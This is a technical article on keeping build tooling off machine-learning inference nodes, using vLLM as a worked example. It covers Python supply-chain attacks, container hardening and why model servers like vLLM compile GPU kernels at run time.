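# Separating build and inference environments in machine-learning systems

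## From source code to a running model server

Separating build and inference environments is a software security practice in which an organisation that runs a machine-learning service compiles and assembles its software on one set of machines and runs the finished software on another. The first set, together with its credentials and network, is the build environment. The second is the inference environment, where a trained model answers requests. Each machine in the inference environment is an inference node and usually has graphics processors (GPUs). It holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the text that users send, and the keys the service uses to reach other systems, none of which a build machine needs.

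Build tooling means compilers, package installers and other programs that turn source code or packages into runnable software. An artifact is any file that the build produces and the inference environment uses.

vLLM, an open-source program that loads a language model and answers requests, is a good case to follow from one end to the other, because so many people run it. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts more than 5.6 million monthly installs through pip, Python's standard package installer, and more than 2.5 million monthly downloads of vLLM's ready-made images. The model can be Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights.

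### From repository to answered request

vLLM begins as text in a public repository on GitHub. Most of it is Python, with parts in C++, Rust and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. In June 2026 developers merged 1,918 changes, about 64 a day. Fetching the code takes only a source-control client such as git, and at this point nothing in it has run.

The code cannot run without packages that other people maintain. PyTorch does the numerical work, Transformers supplies model definitions, and FlashInfer supplies kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Each depends on further packages, known as transitive dependencies. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, though no relevant vLLM code had changed. FlashInfer had published a new version in between, and the build had picked it up. That release was not malicious, but the build would have picked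 up a malicious one in the same way. The project now generates lock files that fix the version of every package in its test system, including transitive dependencies. Someone who installs vLLM with pip does not get those lock files, so pip chooses versions at install time, within the ranges that vLLM and its dependencies declare.

Next, a build machine compiles the C++, CUDA and Rust code. vLLM's *GPU* installation guide calls for version 13 or later of the GCC compiler, and the machine also needs Nvidia's CUDA compiler, nvcc, and a Rust toolchain. It needs a network connection because the build by default fetches CUTLASS, an Nvidia code library, from GitHub before compilation starts. It does not need a GPU, since the compiler takes the target GPU types as a setting. According to vLLM's *update pytorch version* guide, a build with no saved compiler output can take more than five hours on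 the project's build service. Most users skip this step and download the result, a package file called a wheel. vLLM publishes seven wheels per release for different processors and CUDA versions.

The wheel then goes into a container image, an archive of a whole file system that Docker or a similar program can start as an isolated process. The image holds Python, the system libraries, vLLM and all its packages. The machine that builds the image needs an installer, a network connection and often a compiler. In an example from vLLM's *Using Docker* guide, a build on an Nvidia GH200 server took about 25 minutes, used 15 gigabytes of memory and produced a 6.93-gigabyte image. The vLLM project publishes 11 images per release on Docker Hub, a public registry.

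The inference node is first used at this stage. In the guide's example, the operator runs one command there. Docker downloads the image if the node lacks it and starts a container with access to the GPUs. It also connects the container to a folder of model files on the host, passes in an access token for Hugging Face (the site that hosts most open weights), and opens a network port. vLLM downloads the weights of Qwen3-0.6B from Hugging Face unless the folder already has them, so the weights reach the node separately from the image and aren't part of any build step. The command identifies the image by the tag "latest", which the project moves to each new release, so the same command can start different code a month later.

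The server process loads the weights into GPU memory and, in many configurations, compiles more kernels for the model and GPU. A client then sends a prompt over the network. The server converts the text to tokens, the units the model reads and writes, runs the model repeatedly to produce new tokens, and sends them back as text. For this last part, the node needs a GPU driver, a container program, the image and the weights, but not git or pip.

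### How much of it is other people's code

Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, lists 617 packages on the page for its *vllm-openai* server image. Some come from Python's package index and some from the operating system. The number of separate projects is somewhat smaller, since the video library aom appears both under its own name and as an operating-system package.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) report a much larger count in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They picked 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering every role from data collection through training to serving and monitoring, and resolved the dependencies of each. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages directly. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The projects themselves account for 82.6 million of those lines,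 so dependencies add nearly four lines for every line in the projects.

No inference node carries all of that, because the stack includes training and data tools that a model server never loads. The count is also too low because the researchers recorded only direct dependencies for components in C and C++, which are common in GPU software. The 617 figure is a better guide to what is installed on a node, while the 11,508 figure is closer to the number of packages whose maintainers an organisation trusts if it trains, serves and monitors its own models.

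### Wheels and source distributions

Python packages come as source distributions or wheels, and the format determines whether installing a package runs its author's code. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* page gives the example of pip 23.3.1, which is available as a source distribution, pip-23.3.1.tar.gz, and as a wheel, pip-23.3.1-py3-none-any.whl.

A wheel is a ZIP archive of exactly the files to install on the target machine. If the package has parts written in C++ or Rust, the wheel contains them already compiled for one operating system and processor type. The installer unpacks the archive and puts each file in the correct directory. The wheel also includes a list with a hash of each file. Checking the hashes catches a damaged download but not a malicious package, because whoever makes the wheel also writes the list.

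Pip cannot install a source distribution directly. It first calls a build backend, a program specified by the package, to build a wheel from the source code on the same machine. The backend may run a compiler and anything else the package's author has put into the build.

When pip finds no suitable wheel, it builds the package from the source distribution instead, and the user may not notice. This can happen with a new Python version or an unusual processor if the publisher has not yet uploaded a matching wheel. The same install command can therefore copy files on one machine and run a third party's build script on another.

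### Four moments at which that code can run

In a supply-chain compromise, harmful code arrives through a supplier, package or build system that the victim trusts. The attacker does not have to break into the victim's server, because the victim's own tools fetch the code and run it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a signature may not help. An attacker who controls a project's build pipeline can obtain valid signatures for malicious output, because the legitimate system produced it. They cite the early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models. The damage depends largely on when the harmful code runs and on which machine.

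When a package is built, build scripts, backends and compiler plug-ins run with the permissions of whoever started the build. They can read the source tree and any credentials they can reach, and they can alter the output. That is all they can access on a dedicated build machine, but on an inference node they may also be able to access the model weights and the service's keys.

**When a package is installed.** Installing a source distribution also builds it. Unpacking a wheel writes files but executes none of the package's code. However, a participant in *Idea*, a Python forum thread about startup files, noted that installers let a package overwrite files belonging to other packages. A compromised minor dependency could replace part of a popular module with code that runs when somebody imports that module. Unlike wheels, operating-system packages for Debian and Ubuntu can include scripts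 that the installer runs with full administrator rights.

Startup hooks let an installed Python package run code before any program imports it. When the Python interpreter starts, it imports a module called `site` before running the first line of the user's program. That module searches the directories of installed packages for files ending in `.pth`. Each line of a `.pth` file normally names a directory in which Python should look for modules. But if a line begins with the word "import", Python executes the whole line as code, and semicolons allow any number of further statements on it. Python then imports a module named `sitecustomize`, if one exists.

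A package can therefore run its code in every Python process that uses the installation by placing one small file in the right directory, which a wheel can do. Those processes include the model server, a health check, and even pip when someone runs it to remove the package. According to Python's *site* documentation, the code runs even if nothing uses the module in question. The exception is an interpreter started with -S, which disables the site module and the search paths it normally sets up.

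*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), which proposed changing this part of Python, noted that recent supply-chain attacks had used .pth files in this way. Python 3.15 therefore introduces a second kind of file, ending in .start, which can only name a function inside an installed module. Import lines in .pth files still run in 3.15 unless a .start file of the same name replaces them, and Python will ignore them from version 3.18. With .start files, an auditor can see from a directory listing which packages run code at startup and can then read the function. A malicious package can still name a malicious function. The Python Steering Council's *PEP 829* decision accepted the change but asked for the text to acknowledge that this wider threat is unchanged. The change is still some way off for vLLM, whose installation guide lists Python 3.11 to 3.14, all of which follow the old rules.

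Data files can carry code too. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious payloads, which ran on any machine that loaded the models. An operator who checks every package but downloads weights from an unknown account is still exposed to this kind of attack.

By the time the server handles a request, it has imported hundreds of modules into the processes that handle users' prompts. Python doesn't isolate modules in the same process, so a harmful one can read what the others read. It can also stay inactive until a real request arrives, in which case a test that only builds the image and starts the server won't reveal it. Some servers also compile a kernel the first time a request needs it, so part of the build happens during serving.

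### Three degrees of separation

People use the word "separate" for at least three arrangements, and they differ a good deal in what they protect.

The weakest form of separation is by stage. A single Dockerfile defines several stages, and a later stage can copy chosen files from an earlier one and leave the rest behind. In vLLM's *Dockerfile*, as Luu explains it, a base stage provides the CUDA tools, a build stage compiles the wheels, and a runtime stage installs them. Stages can keep a compiler out of the finished image, but they don't have to. A reply in the vLLM forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?* explains that nvcc and gcc stay in vLLM's image because several of its dependencies compile code at run time. Stages also don't change where the build happens, so all of them can run on one machine, over one network connection.

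Separation by image means building in one container image and serving from another, so that the serving image can omit whatever only the build needed. It does not determine where the serving image is built. For example, vLLM's Docker guide explains how to add optional audio packages by extending the official image with a layer that runs an installer, which works equally well on a build server and on the inference node. The guide also offers a setting that compiles only for the current machine's GPU type, which is convenient when building on the inference node. In that case, the installer and any build scripts it triggers run on the production machine, and only the container isolates them from everything else there.

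Separating environments means using different machines, credentials and networks. vLLM's release system does part of this within its build side. Under vLLM's documented policy for nightly builds, only a small publishing queue receives the token that can publish images to Docker Hub. The workers that compile code don't receive it, so a malicious package running during compilation could not steal it from them. The package could still tamper with the wheel, which the same build step compiles and uploads to the project's public storage.

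The same limit applies to separating build and inference environments. If the two share no machines, credentials or network, code that runs during a build or installation can't access user prompts or production keys. But code that gets into the artifact is deployed with it to the inference node, and runs there when the process starts or a request comes in.

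## Why inference nodes should not carry build tools

Attackers get code running on an inference node in two main ways. Some exploit a flaw in the model server that lets an outsider run commands. Others plant the code in a package or artifact that the operator then installs or deploys. The code starts with the permissions of the process it runs in, and it can do harm without any build tools. Build tools let it do more, and a package installer can also bring an attacker's code onto the node in the first place.

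### What an attacker can reach from an inference node

Code running in the server process can read whatever the server reads, including the weights and the prompts. The process's environment variables often hold keys, such as the Hugging Face token in the vLLM example. A gateway that forwards requests to commercial models holds a key for each provider, and anyone with one of those keys can run up charges on the organisation's account.

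*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack on users of PyTorch's nightly test versions. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, Python's public package index. The nightly versions needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but pip preferred the copy on PyPI. The malware sent the attacker usernames, IP addresses, environment variables and files from the user's home directory. On an inference node, those variables hold the service's credentials, rather than the single developer's credentials found on a laptop.

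Many inference nodes belong to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and supervises containers. *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2022), from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers what an attacker can reach from a compromised container. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod (one or more containers that run together) a token for the cluster's control interface, and an attacker who takes over the pod can read it. Pods on cloud machines can often also reach the metadata service, an internal address that provides details of the cloud set-up and sometimes short-lived credentials. With those credentials, an attacker can use whatever cloud role the operator gave the machine, which may include access to storage that holds other models or user records. Pods can also connect to each other unless an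 administrator forbids it, so an attacker can use one compromised model server to attack other pods.

How much network access an attacker needs depends on the target. A provider key is a short string that fits in a single web request. The weights of Qwen3-0.6B take up about 1.2 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 0.6 billion parameters. The weights of very large models run to hundreds of gigabytes, so stealing them takes a fast connection or a lot of time.

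Some attackers don't need to copy data out of the system. NSA and CISA note that criminals also target clusters for their computing power, often to mine cryptocurrency. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers of AI systems are shifting towards changing a model's outputs or slowing it down. Permission to write to the weights or the server's code is more useful for this than an outbound connection.

### Installers and the network access they need

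Running a package installer on the node lets publishers run code there, because installing a source distribution executes its author's build script. Attackers rely on this heavily. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detector that was run on PyPI from March to June 2024, when 8,249 new packages appeared. It found 219 previously unknown malicious packages, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. Of these packages, 94.4% ran their harmful code at installation and 4.2% on import. Source distributions made up about 95% of the 39,420 downloads. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025), an analysis of 4,456 reports of malicious packages from 2017 to 2025, also lists installation hooks among the three dominant methods, along with names that resemble a popular package's and name collisions like the torchtriton one.

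The 94.4% figure describes newly uploaded packages, many of which depend on somebody installing them by mistake. An attacker who takes over an established package does not have to rely on code that runs during installation. Chainguard reported that the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM used wheels, which run no code when pip unpacks them. The install-time share could therefore be much lower for compromised popular packages.

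Operators can't expect a patch for code execution during a build. Chainguard's *The importance of toolchain security in NIST's SSDF* points out that Go's developers treat it as a vulnerability and fix it. Most other language projects, including Python, would close a report of it as intended behaviour.

An intruder who is already on the node can easily use pip to fetch more software, and malicious packages use it the same way. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), which classifies the harmful code in 370 Python packages, records 39 instances of code that installs further packages while it runs. In a separate test for *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, the detector missed 19 malicious packages. Six of them fetched their harmful code from a remote repository at run time, so scanning the packages could not reveal it. That download fails on a node with no route to the repository.

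An installer needs to reach at least a package index, and a source-control client such as git needs to reach a repository. Even if the firewall allows connections only to PyPI, an attacker can use it to bring in tools, because anyone can upload packages there. Many clusters are more open than that, because Kubernetes applies no network policies by default. NSA and CISA recommend a default policy that denies all traffic in both directions, with exceptions for the connections a service needs. A node that installs packages at start-up needs an exception that is hard to narrow, while a node that receives a finished image from an internal registry does not.

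### Compilers

A compiler turns source code into a native program, which the processor runs directly. According to *Compiler executed in container*, the documentation for a detection rule from the monitoring software company Datadog, attackers sometimes deliver their tools as source code and compile them on the victim's machine, mainly because this makes the tools harder to detect and analyse. Malware scanners often look for known files, and a freshly compiled program may match none of them. Compiling on the node also fits the program to the node's libraries and processor, which helps with exploits that work only on one exact version of the operating system.

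The image on a GPU server may include nvcc, which an intruder can use to build GPU programs for the installed card. This is only a modest advantage, because an attacker can compile the same program elsewhere and upload it. Publishers of malicious packages gain very little from a compiler on the node, since they can put compiled code in a wheel. The false torchtriton package, for example, contained a compiled binary and needed no compiler on the victim's machine.

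### Storage that is both writable and executable

Pip writes Python modules and compiled libraries to disk for Python to load, and a compiler writes programs or libraries for the server to run. Both therefore need a directory where the server process can create files and then execute them, and an intruder can put their own program there. NSA and CISA warn that, by default, someone who can run code in a container can also create files in it, download scripts and modify the application.

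An intruder on an inference node could replace one module of the model server with a copy that saves every prompt. The change lasts until somebody replaces the container, or longer if it is in a folder that the container shares with the host, such as the model folder in the vLLM example. If the server can write to that folder, the intruder can also swap the weights for those of a model that behaves differently. An intruder who can write to Python's package directory can leave a startup hook there.

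A read-only file system prevents much of this. Kubernetes (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator makes the container's root file system read-only and leaves a few temporary directories writable. It also warns that software that unpacks files into its own container at start-up can have problems. A model server that compiles at start-up has the same difficulty, so its operator has to leave at least one directory writable for new code.

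### Compiler processes as an alarm

Datadog's rule raises an alert when a compiler process starts inside a container, "which is bad practice outside of build services". A stricter companion recommendation, Datadog's *Containers should not execute compilers*, calls for production containers without compilers, because the image build should already have produced every binary.

An alert for compiler processes is more useful when legitimate activity rarely triggers it. On a node that never compiles code in normal operation, a single compiler process is enough reason to isolate the node and investigate. The cause may be an employee who built a tool by hand, but the operator will want to know about that too.

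The first step in Datadog's instructions for handling a compiler alert is to check whether the behaviour is expected, as when approved software compiles additional files on startup. Many model servers do this. If a service has 200 nodes and each restarts its server once a week, compiling kernels each time, the security team receives at least 200 alerts a week. An alert caused by an intruder would look much like the others, and most teams would switch the rule off.

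If a rule that watches for new processes makes an exception for compilers started by the model server, the exception also covers an intruder who came in through a flaw in the server, because the intruder's commands run from the same server process. A narrower exception could specify the exact command, source file and output directory, but somebody would have to keep that list up to date because the generated code differs with the model, GPU type and software version. Some compilers also run as libraries inside the server process, so the rule misses them because they start no process of their own.

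The same reasoning applies to pip, git and connections to a package index. If the node has no reason to use them, any use is suspicious, and the security team has time to investigate every case.

### Official guidance

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers build systems. The latest final version NIST lists is Version 1.1, from February 2022. Task PO.5.1 in *SSDF Version 1.2*, a draft from December 2025, calls for organisations to separate and protect every environment they use in software development. NIST's optional examples include using network segmentation and access controls to keep these environments apart from each other and from production, so that an attacker can't move between them, and allowing each development environment only the internet access it needs. The task itself implies a boundary between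 building and production, which is impossible on a node that both compiles and serves.

The official texts are less specific about what a production image should contain. NSA and CISA advise administrators to run containers with immutable file systems where possible and to delete unused components. This advice rules out a compiler on a server that never compiles, but it doesn't settle whether a server that compiles at every start should have one, since the compiler is then in use.

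Leftover tools easily reach production in containers because a team can create an image in development, test it, and copy it into production without modification (NIST, 2017). The copied image still contains any compiler that the developers needed.

In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urge organisations to limit unnecessary system access and external connectivity, and to isolate systems that don't need to be exposed. The advice on connectivity supports closing the outbound access that installers need. The agencies also warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They do not recommend hardened, minimal base images, although Carty writes in *Responding to the Five Eyes guidance on AI and cyber risk*, on Chainguard's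 blog, that they specifically do. The case for minimal images therefore has to rest on other grounds.

### What smaller images remove

Vendors of minimal images usually argue for them with counts of CVEs, the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that scanners look for. Chainguard advertises an average reduction of 97.6% for its own images. Independent researchers have found large reductions too. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) ran 15 machine-learning containers, built on images from 2020 to 2022, on their normal tasks, recorded which files each one opened, and deleted the rest. This cut known vulnerabilities by 66% to 99%. In an image of TensorFlow Serving, a program that answers requests much as vLLM does, the number fell from 887 to 8, and the server kept the same accuracy and response time.

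One package, linux-libc-dev, accounted for 462 of the 887 reported vulnerabilities. It contains Linux kernel header files, which are needed to compile C programs but not to run a model server. Scanners attribute the kernel's vulnerabilities to this package because it comes from the same source code, but the headers are text, and a container uses its host's kernel. Deleting them shortens the scanner's report by more than half without fixing any of those kernel flaws, so the count is a weaker argument for removing build tools than it appears.

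*SBOMproof* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about vulnerability counts. It compared versions of 20 popular containers based on Debian Linux with versions based on the much smaller Alpine Linux. The Debian versions had about five times as many packages, and the vulnerability counts showed a similar gap, but part of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping. Alpine's security tracker lists a vulnerability only once a fix exists, while Debian's also lists unfixed ones. For similar versions of the download tool wget, the Alpine tracker listed no known vulnerabilities and the Debian tracker listed two.

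A count of available commands is closer to what an intruder would care about. *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach* (2025) uses it to compare the standard image for Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, with the official slim version, which omits compilers and other development packages. Across 20 projects, the slim version's attack surface was 47.7% smaller by this measure. Node.js is not a model server, and the count gives a compiler and a text formatter equal weight. Still, the study compares a development image with a runtime image fairly directly, and the researchers were not selling an image.

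### The interpreter objection

Removing gcc from a Python server does not stop an intruder from stealing the weights or a provider key, because a few lines of Python are enough to do it. The Python interpreter can read any file that the server can read, open network connections and start other programs. It can also call functions in the system's compiled libraries through ctypes, a module in its standard library.

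The objection is mostly correct, and evidence on malicious packages supports it. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* records 244 instances of shell command execution and 35 of binary execution. Attackers in that sample mostly used what was already on the machine. Removing the compiler therefore does not by itself make an image safe. The objection is much weaker against measures that also restrict Python, so the order in which an operator adopts the measures matters.

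Restricting outbound connections gives the most protection. The restriction applies equally to Python code, shell commands and compiled programs. It stops an attacker from downloading more tools, from sending weights and keys to an outside machine and, if the rules cover internal addresses, from reaching the metadata service and neighbouring pods. An attacker who controls the server can still hide stolen data in its responses to their own requests, and a gateway must still keep its connections to model providers open.

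The next measure against malicious packages is to keep installation off the inference node, because many of them run their code during installation. Removing the installer only slightly hinders an intruder who is already on the node. Python's standard library normally includes ensurepip, a module that restores pip from a bundled copy, and an intruder with network access can download files without pip.

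Locked storage matters more against that intruder. If no writable directory permits execution, the intruder can't run an uploaded program from disk or load an uploaded compiled library into Python. The protection is partial because Python scripts still run, since the interpreter only has to read them, and Linux can also run a program held in memory. But if the application's files are read-only, the intruder can't alter the server on disk, and replacing the container removes whatever was running in memory.

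Whether a server needs a compiler to run matters more than whether one is installed. A server that compiles at start-up needs storage that is both writable and executable, and some servers also download source code or packages first. Once the server no longer needs to do either, the operator can withdraw those permissions, and an intruder who has only Python loses them too. Removing the compiler is the last step, because deleting gcc while leaving the network open and the storage writable would change very little, and the objection is right in that case.

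## Why model servers compile code while they run

Most server software reaches production already compiled. Model servers are an exception because the fastest kernel for an operation depends on the GPU, the model's dimensions, the number format and the batch size (how much input the GPU processes at once). The people who package the software can't know these in advance. vLLM's wheel contains compiled kernels for many GPU types, but the server also generates and compiles more specialised ones after it starts. With this just-in-time (JIT) compilation, the machine that runs the code also compiles it, at start-up or on first use.

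### Too many kernels to ship

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic. A kernel for it splits the matrices into blocks that the GPU processes in parallel, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. The page *torch.compile integration* in vLLM's developer documentation shows a log in which PyTorch's compiler timed ways of doing one multiplication for a batch of eight tokens. The fastest of the ten results took 0.0130 milliseconds and the slowest 0.0215. The default routine, from Nvidia's cuBLAS library, took 0.0160. The other nine, including the fastest and slowest, came from one template and differed only in settings such as block size, so a poor choice of settings could make the multiplication take 65% longer than the best one.

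The number of combinations of GPU, model size, number format and batch size grows quickly. vLLM's installation guide lists the T4, A100, L4, H100 and B200 among the GPUs it supports, and each is a different hardware target. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how vLLM starts up, covers 22 models with nine hidden sizes (the width of the vectors that pass between layers). With four number formats and batch sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a single multiplication would need 5 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 720 versions, minus those that older GPUs can't run. Each layer contains several multiplications, and the fastest kernels often combine one with the operations next to it, which adds more versions.

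In a reply in *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*, a developer says that vLLM compiles at run time so it can optimise for one model and one type of hardware without "a gigantic binary".

Compilers also save developers work. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* (Govedič, Zou and colleagues) describes an optimisation that lets GPUs exchange data while they calculate. Adding it by hand would have meant editing the code of each of the hundreds of models that vLLM supports. As a compiler feature, it took two additions, which work for all of them. This is a good reason to use a compiler, but not a reason to run it on one machine rather than another.

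### torch.compile

vLLM runs torch.compile, PyTorch's own JIT compiler, by default. SGLang, another open-source model server, runs it only if the operator enables it, according to AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS*, a guide to serving models on Amazon's Kubernetes service. SGLang also uses Triton and FlashInfer kernels, so its nodes usually need compilers even with torch.compile off.

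Dynamo first interprets the model's forward function, the Python code that passes an input through every layer, and records its operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) as a graph. If Dynamo reaches an operation it doesn't support, such as writing to disk, it ends the graph, lets Python run that operation, and starts another graph. In vLLM's log for the small model Llama-3.2-1B, this stage took about 15 seconds and produced two Python files, one containing the graph and the other a rewritten function that calls it. Dynamo runs inside the server process and calls no outside tools.

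vLLM then cuts the graph at each attention operation, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. In this example, that leaves 17 pieces between the attention operations, but only three of them are different: the one before the first attention operation, the one after the last, and the one that repeats in between. The server can compile the repeating piece once and use it 15 times.

Inductor merges small operations in each piece into a single kernel, which is called fusion, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to GPU memory and read back. AWS estimates that this reduces a layer from 15–30 kernels to about 10. Inductor writes the kernels as source code, mostly in Triton for the GPU and in C++ for the CPU, and saves a Python file for each distinct piece in vLLM's cache directory. Triton compiles the GPU code, while any C++ code needs a compiler such as g++.

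By default, vLLM compiles one version that handles any batch size. The operator can request extra versions for particular sizes, and Inductor then times several variants of each kernel and keeps the fastest. This tuning took about ten seconds for the multiplication described above. vLLM leaves it off by default because it can add minutes to startup.

vLLM finishes all torch.compile work before it accepts its first request, because compiling during serving would delay every user. This also helps a security team, since torch.compile should not start a compiler process on a node that is already serving. Kabakibo and colleagues found that Inductor's part of the work took 11 to 21 seconds across their models when there was no saved output to reuse.

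### Triton

Triton is a Python-based language and compiler for GPU kernels. vLLM uses it to compile both code that Inductor generates and kernels that developers write by hand.

Most of Triton's compiler is a library that runs inside the Python process. It translates a kernel into PTX, Nvidia's intermediate code, and then runs Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, as a separate program. Triton's package includes a copy of ptxas, so this step needs neither nvcc nor a full CUDA installation. The output is a .cubin file, which contains machine code for one type of GPU.

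Triton also needs a C compiler, such as gcc, and Python's C header files. Python can't load a .cubin file onto the GPU by itself, so Triton includes a short C program, driver.c, that does it. Triton compiles this program on the node into a shared library, a file of machine code that a running process can load.

The user who started the forum thread *Build VLLM without installing gcc?* wanted to build vLLM on Red Hat's minimal container image without gcc. Installing gcc also installed the kernel-headers package, which has many reported vulnerabilities. That package contains the same kind of header files that inflated TensorFlow Serving's vulnerability count. Without gcc, vLLM stopped during start-up with the error "Failed to find C compiler".

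The user was serving Llama 3.1 8B, but the error trace leads to vLLM's code for Mamba, a model architecture that Llama doesn't use. vLLM imports that code whichever model it serves. One Mamba kernel has a Triton setting that checks for the GPU when Python imports the file, and this caused Triton to compile driver.c. An operator therefore can't tell from the model alone whether a server needs gcc.

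An automated reply in the thread said that some users avoid the problem with --enforce-eager, which turns off torch.compile. That option probably would not have helped here, because the server failed while importing its own code, before it had loaded the model or reached torch.compile.

### FlashInfer

FlashInfer provides kernels for attention and several other steps, including sampling, in which the server picks the next token from the model's probabilities. It runs a conventional C++ build on the inference node.

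FlashInfer's tutorial for users of JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, describes the steps for compiling a kernel. FlashInfer generates the kernel's CUDA source code, then starts ninja, a program that manages compilation jobs. Ninja runs nvcc, which calls a C++ compiler such as g++ for the parts that run on the main processor. This produces a shared library in .cache/flashinfer in the user's home directory. FlashInfer loads the library into the running process and, on later starts, loads the saved file instead of compiling again. According to the tutorial, the first compilation of one small kernel takes about 30 seconds.

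Some FlashInfer kernels need fewer compiled versions than others. The small kernel in the tutorial handles two 16-bit number formats with one compiled file, while the attention kernel for generating tokens needs a separate file for each combination of number format and head dimension (the length of the vectors that attention compares).

A missing build tool can stop the server. In the 2026 thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user installed vLLM's official wheel and tried to serve Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. The server failed because it couldn't find nvcc, CUDA's compiler. After the user installed nvcc, the server failed again because it couldn't find cuda_runtime.h, a CUDA header file. The nvcc command in the log was compiling FlashInfer's sampling code for a single GPU type. The user had installed the compiler only for troubleshooting and was asking how to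 keep such tools out of production.

The forum's automated assistant replied that the official wheels contain all the necessary binaries and that the user had probably built vLLM from source, although the log shows otherwise. It then said that no documented package could replace the compilation step. vLLM's current installation guide contradicts both answers. According to the guide, without FlashInfer's precompiled kernels "vLLM downloads and compiles kernels at startup", and the guide includes a command that installs them. The user had tried one package, probably flashinfer-cubin, and saw no change, but the command normally installs a second package as well.

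The downloads mentioned in that warning matter for security because a node in this state needs outbound network access as well as a compiler.

Vultr's *kernel backends*, the cloud provider's guide to running vLLM on Nvidia's B200, describes a milder outcome, in which vLLM falls back to a slower attention implementation if nvcc is missing. Both accounts can be correct, since the guide is about attention and the user's server failed on sampling. An operator who removes nvcc should therefore test the exact version and model before relying on a fallback. Compilation can also fail when the tools are present but the versions don't match. In *FlashInfer latest version is not working with vLLM*, a user who had installed the newest releases of FlashInfer and vLLM in August 2025 reported that the server stopped at the step where FlashInfer starts ninja.

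### DeepGEMM

DeepGEMM is a matrix multiplication library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. vLLM can use it for models with weights in FP8, an 8-bit number format. DeepGEMM includes CUDA source templates and compiles them at run time with the matrix dimensions filled in as constants, which lets the compiler optimise the code further. It calls nvcc by default and produces .cubin files. It can also use NVRTC, Nvidia's compiler in library form, which runs inside the server process.

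A model server may have a lot of code to compile. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports that compiling DeepGEMM kernels could keep a vLLM server at H Company, which builds AI agents, from handling traffic for up to ten minutes.

If nvcc is missing and DeepGEMM has no saved kernels, compilation fails. The operator can turn DeepGEMM off in vLLM's settings, and vLLM then uses other FP8 kernels, which may be slower.

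The four compilers also differ in the storage permissions they need. Python only has to read the files that Inductor writes, and the GPU driver only has to read a .cubin file. But Linux won't load a shared library from a directory where the operator has forbidden execution. FlashInfer's kernels and Triton's driver.c compile to shared libraries, so a server that compiles them needs a directory that is writable and executable.

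### vLLM's official image

Nvidia publishes its CUDA container images in several sizes. "Base" is the smallest, and "devel" adds nvcc, header files and other development tools. vLLM's final image once started from "base" rather than "devel", as shown by an early 2024 version in a collection of old Dockerfiles on Hugging Face. According to a comment in the file, pip already installs the CUDA libraries that the server needs.

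A later copy of the Dockerfile, which a user posted in *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*, starts the final stage from "devel". The comment above that line reads "TODO: Restore to base image after FlashInfer AOT wheel fixed", where AOT (ahead-of-time) means compiled before deployment. The developers evidently planned to use "devel" only until they could ship FlashInfer's kernels already compiled.

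In September 2025 the final stage also needed compilers and git before anyone started the server, because it compiled DeepGEMM and other libraries from source while Docker was building the image. A contributor, bbartels (2025), in *[CI/build] Moves source compilation to build stage*, proposed compiling them in the build stage and copying over only the results. Building the final image would then no longer require those tools in the final stage, and the image could later return to the smaller base. A maintainer asked bbartels to leave FlashInfer where it was, because a fix for its ahead-of-time build was still in progress. In October bbartels closed the proposal in favour of a newer one.

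By early 2026 the Dockerfile had one setting for the "devel" image used for compilation and another for the runtime base image, so developers could compile with one CUDA version and ship another (Smith, *[Docker] Add BUILDER_CUDA_VERSION to decouple build and runtime CUDA versions*).

An image with a smaller base can still contain compilers, because a Dockerfile can install gcc or nvcc on any base. vLLM's official image still compiles code when it runs. Its Docker guide warns that every new container recompiles the model unless the operator attaches a folder with the output of an earlier run. The image therefore has to contain the tools that Triton and Inductor call. For custom images, the installation guide recommends adding FlashInfer's precompiled kernels, which removes much of the need for nvcc, though Triton still needs a C compiler.

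### What compilation gains

AWS says torch.compile raises throughput by 5% to 30% over eager mode, in which Python starts each operation separately, but it gives no test setup for that range. With gains of that size, a service that needs 100 GPUs with compiled kernels would need 105 to 130 without them.

Govedič and colleagues list gains from individual fusions in vLLM. Performance improves by up to 15% when vLLM merges the step in which GPUs add up their partial results with the normalisation that follows. Overlapping communication with calculation improves performance by up to 10%. Merging an activation function (a simple operation on each number) with the conversion of its output to FP8 raised throughput by up to 8% for Llama 3.1 405B on eight AMD MI300 GPUs. These are best cases for different models and hardware, so an operator can't simply add them.

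They also cite a much larger average speed-up, 1.8 to 2 times, on TorchBench, PyTorch's collection of more than 80 test models. That figure is a poor guide to vLLM's speed-up because vLLM already has hand-written kernels for attention and other time-consuming operations, leaving less for a compiler to improve. AWS's range is more relevant, although no published test supports it.

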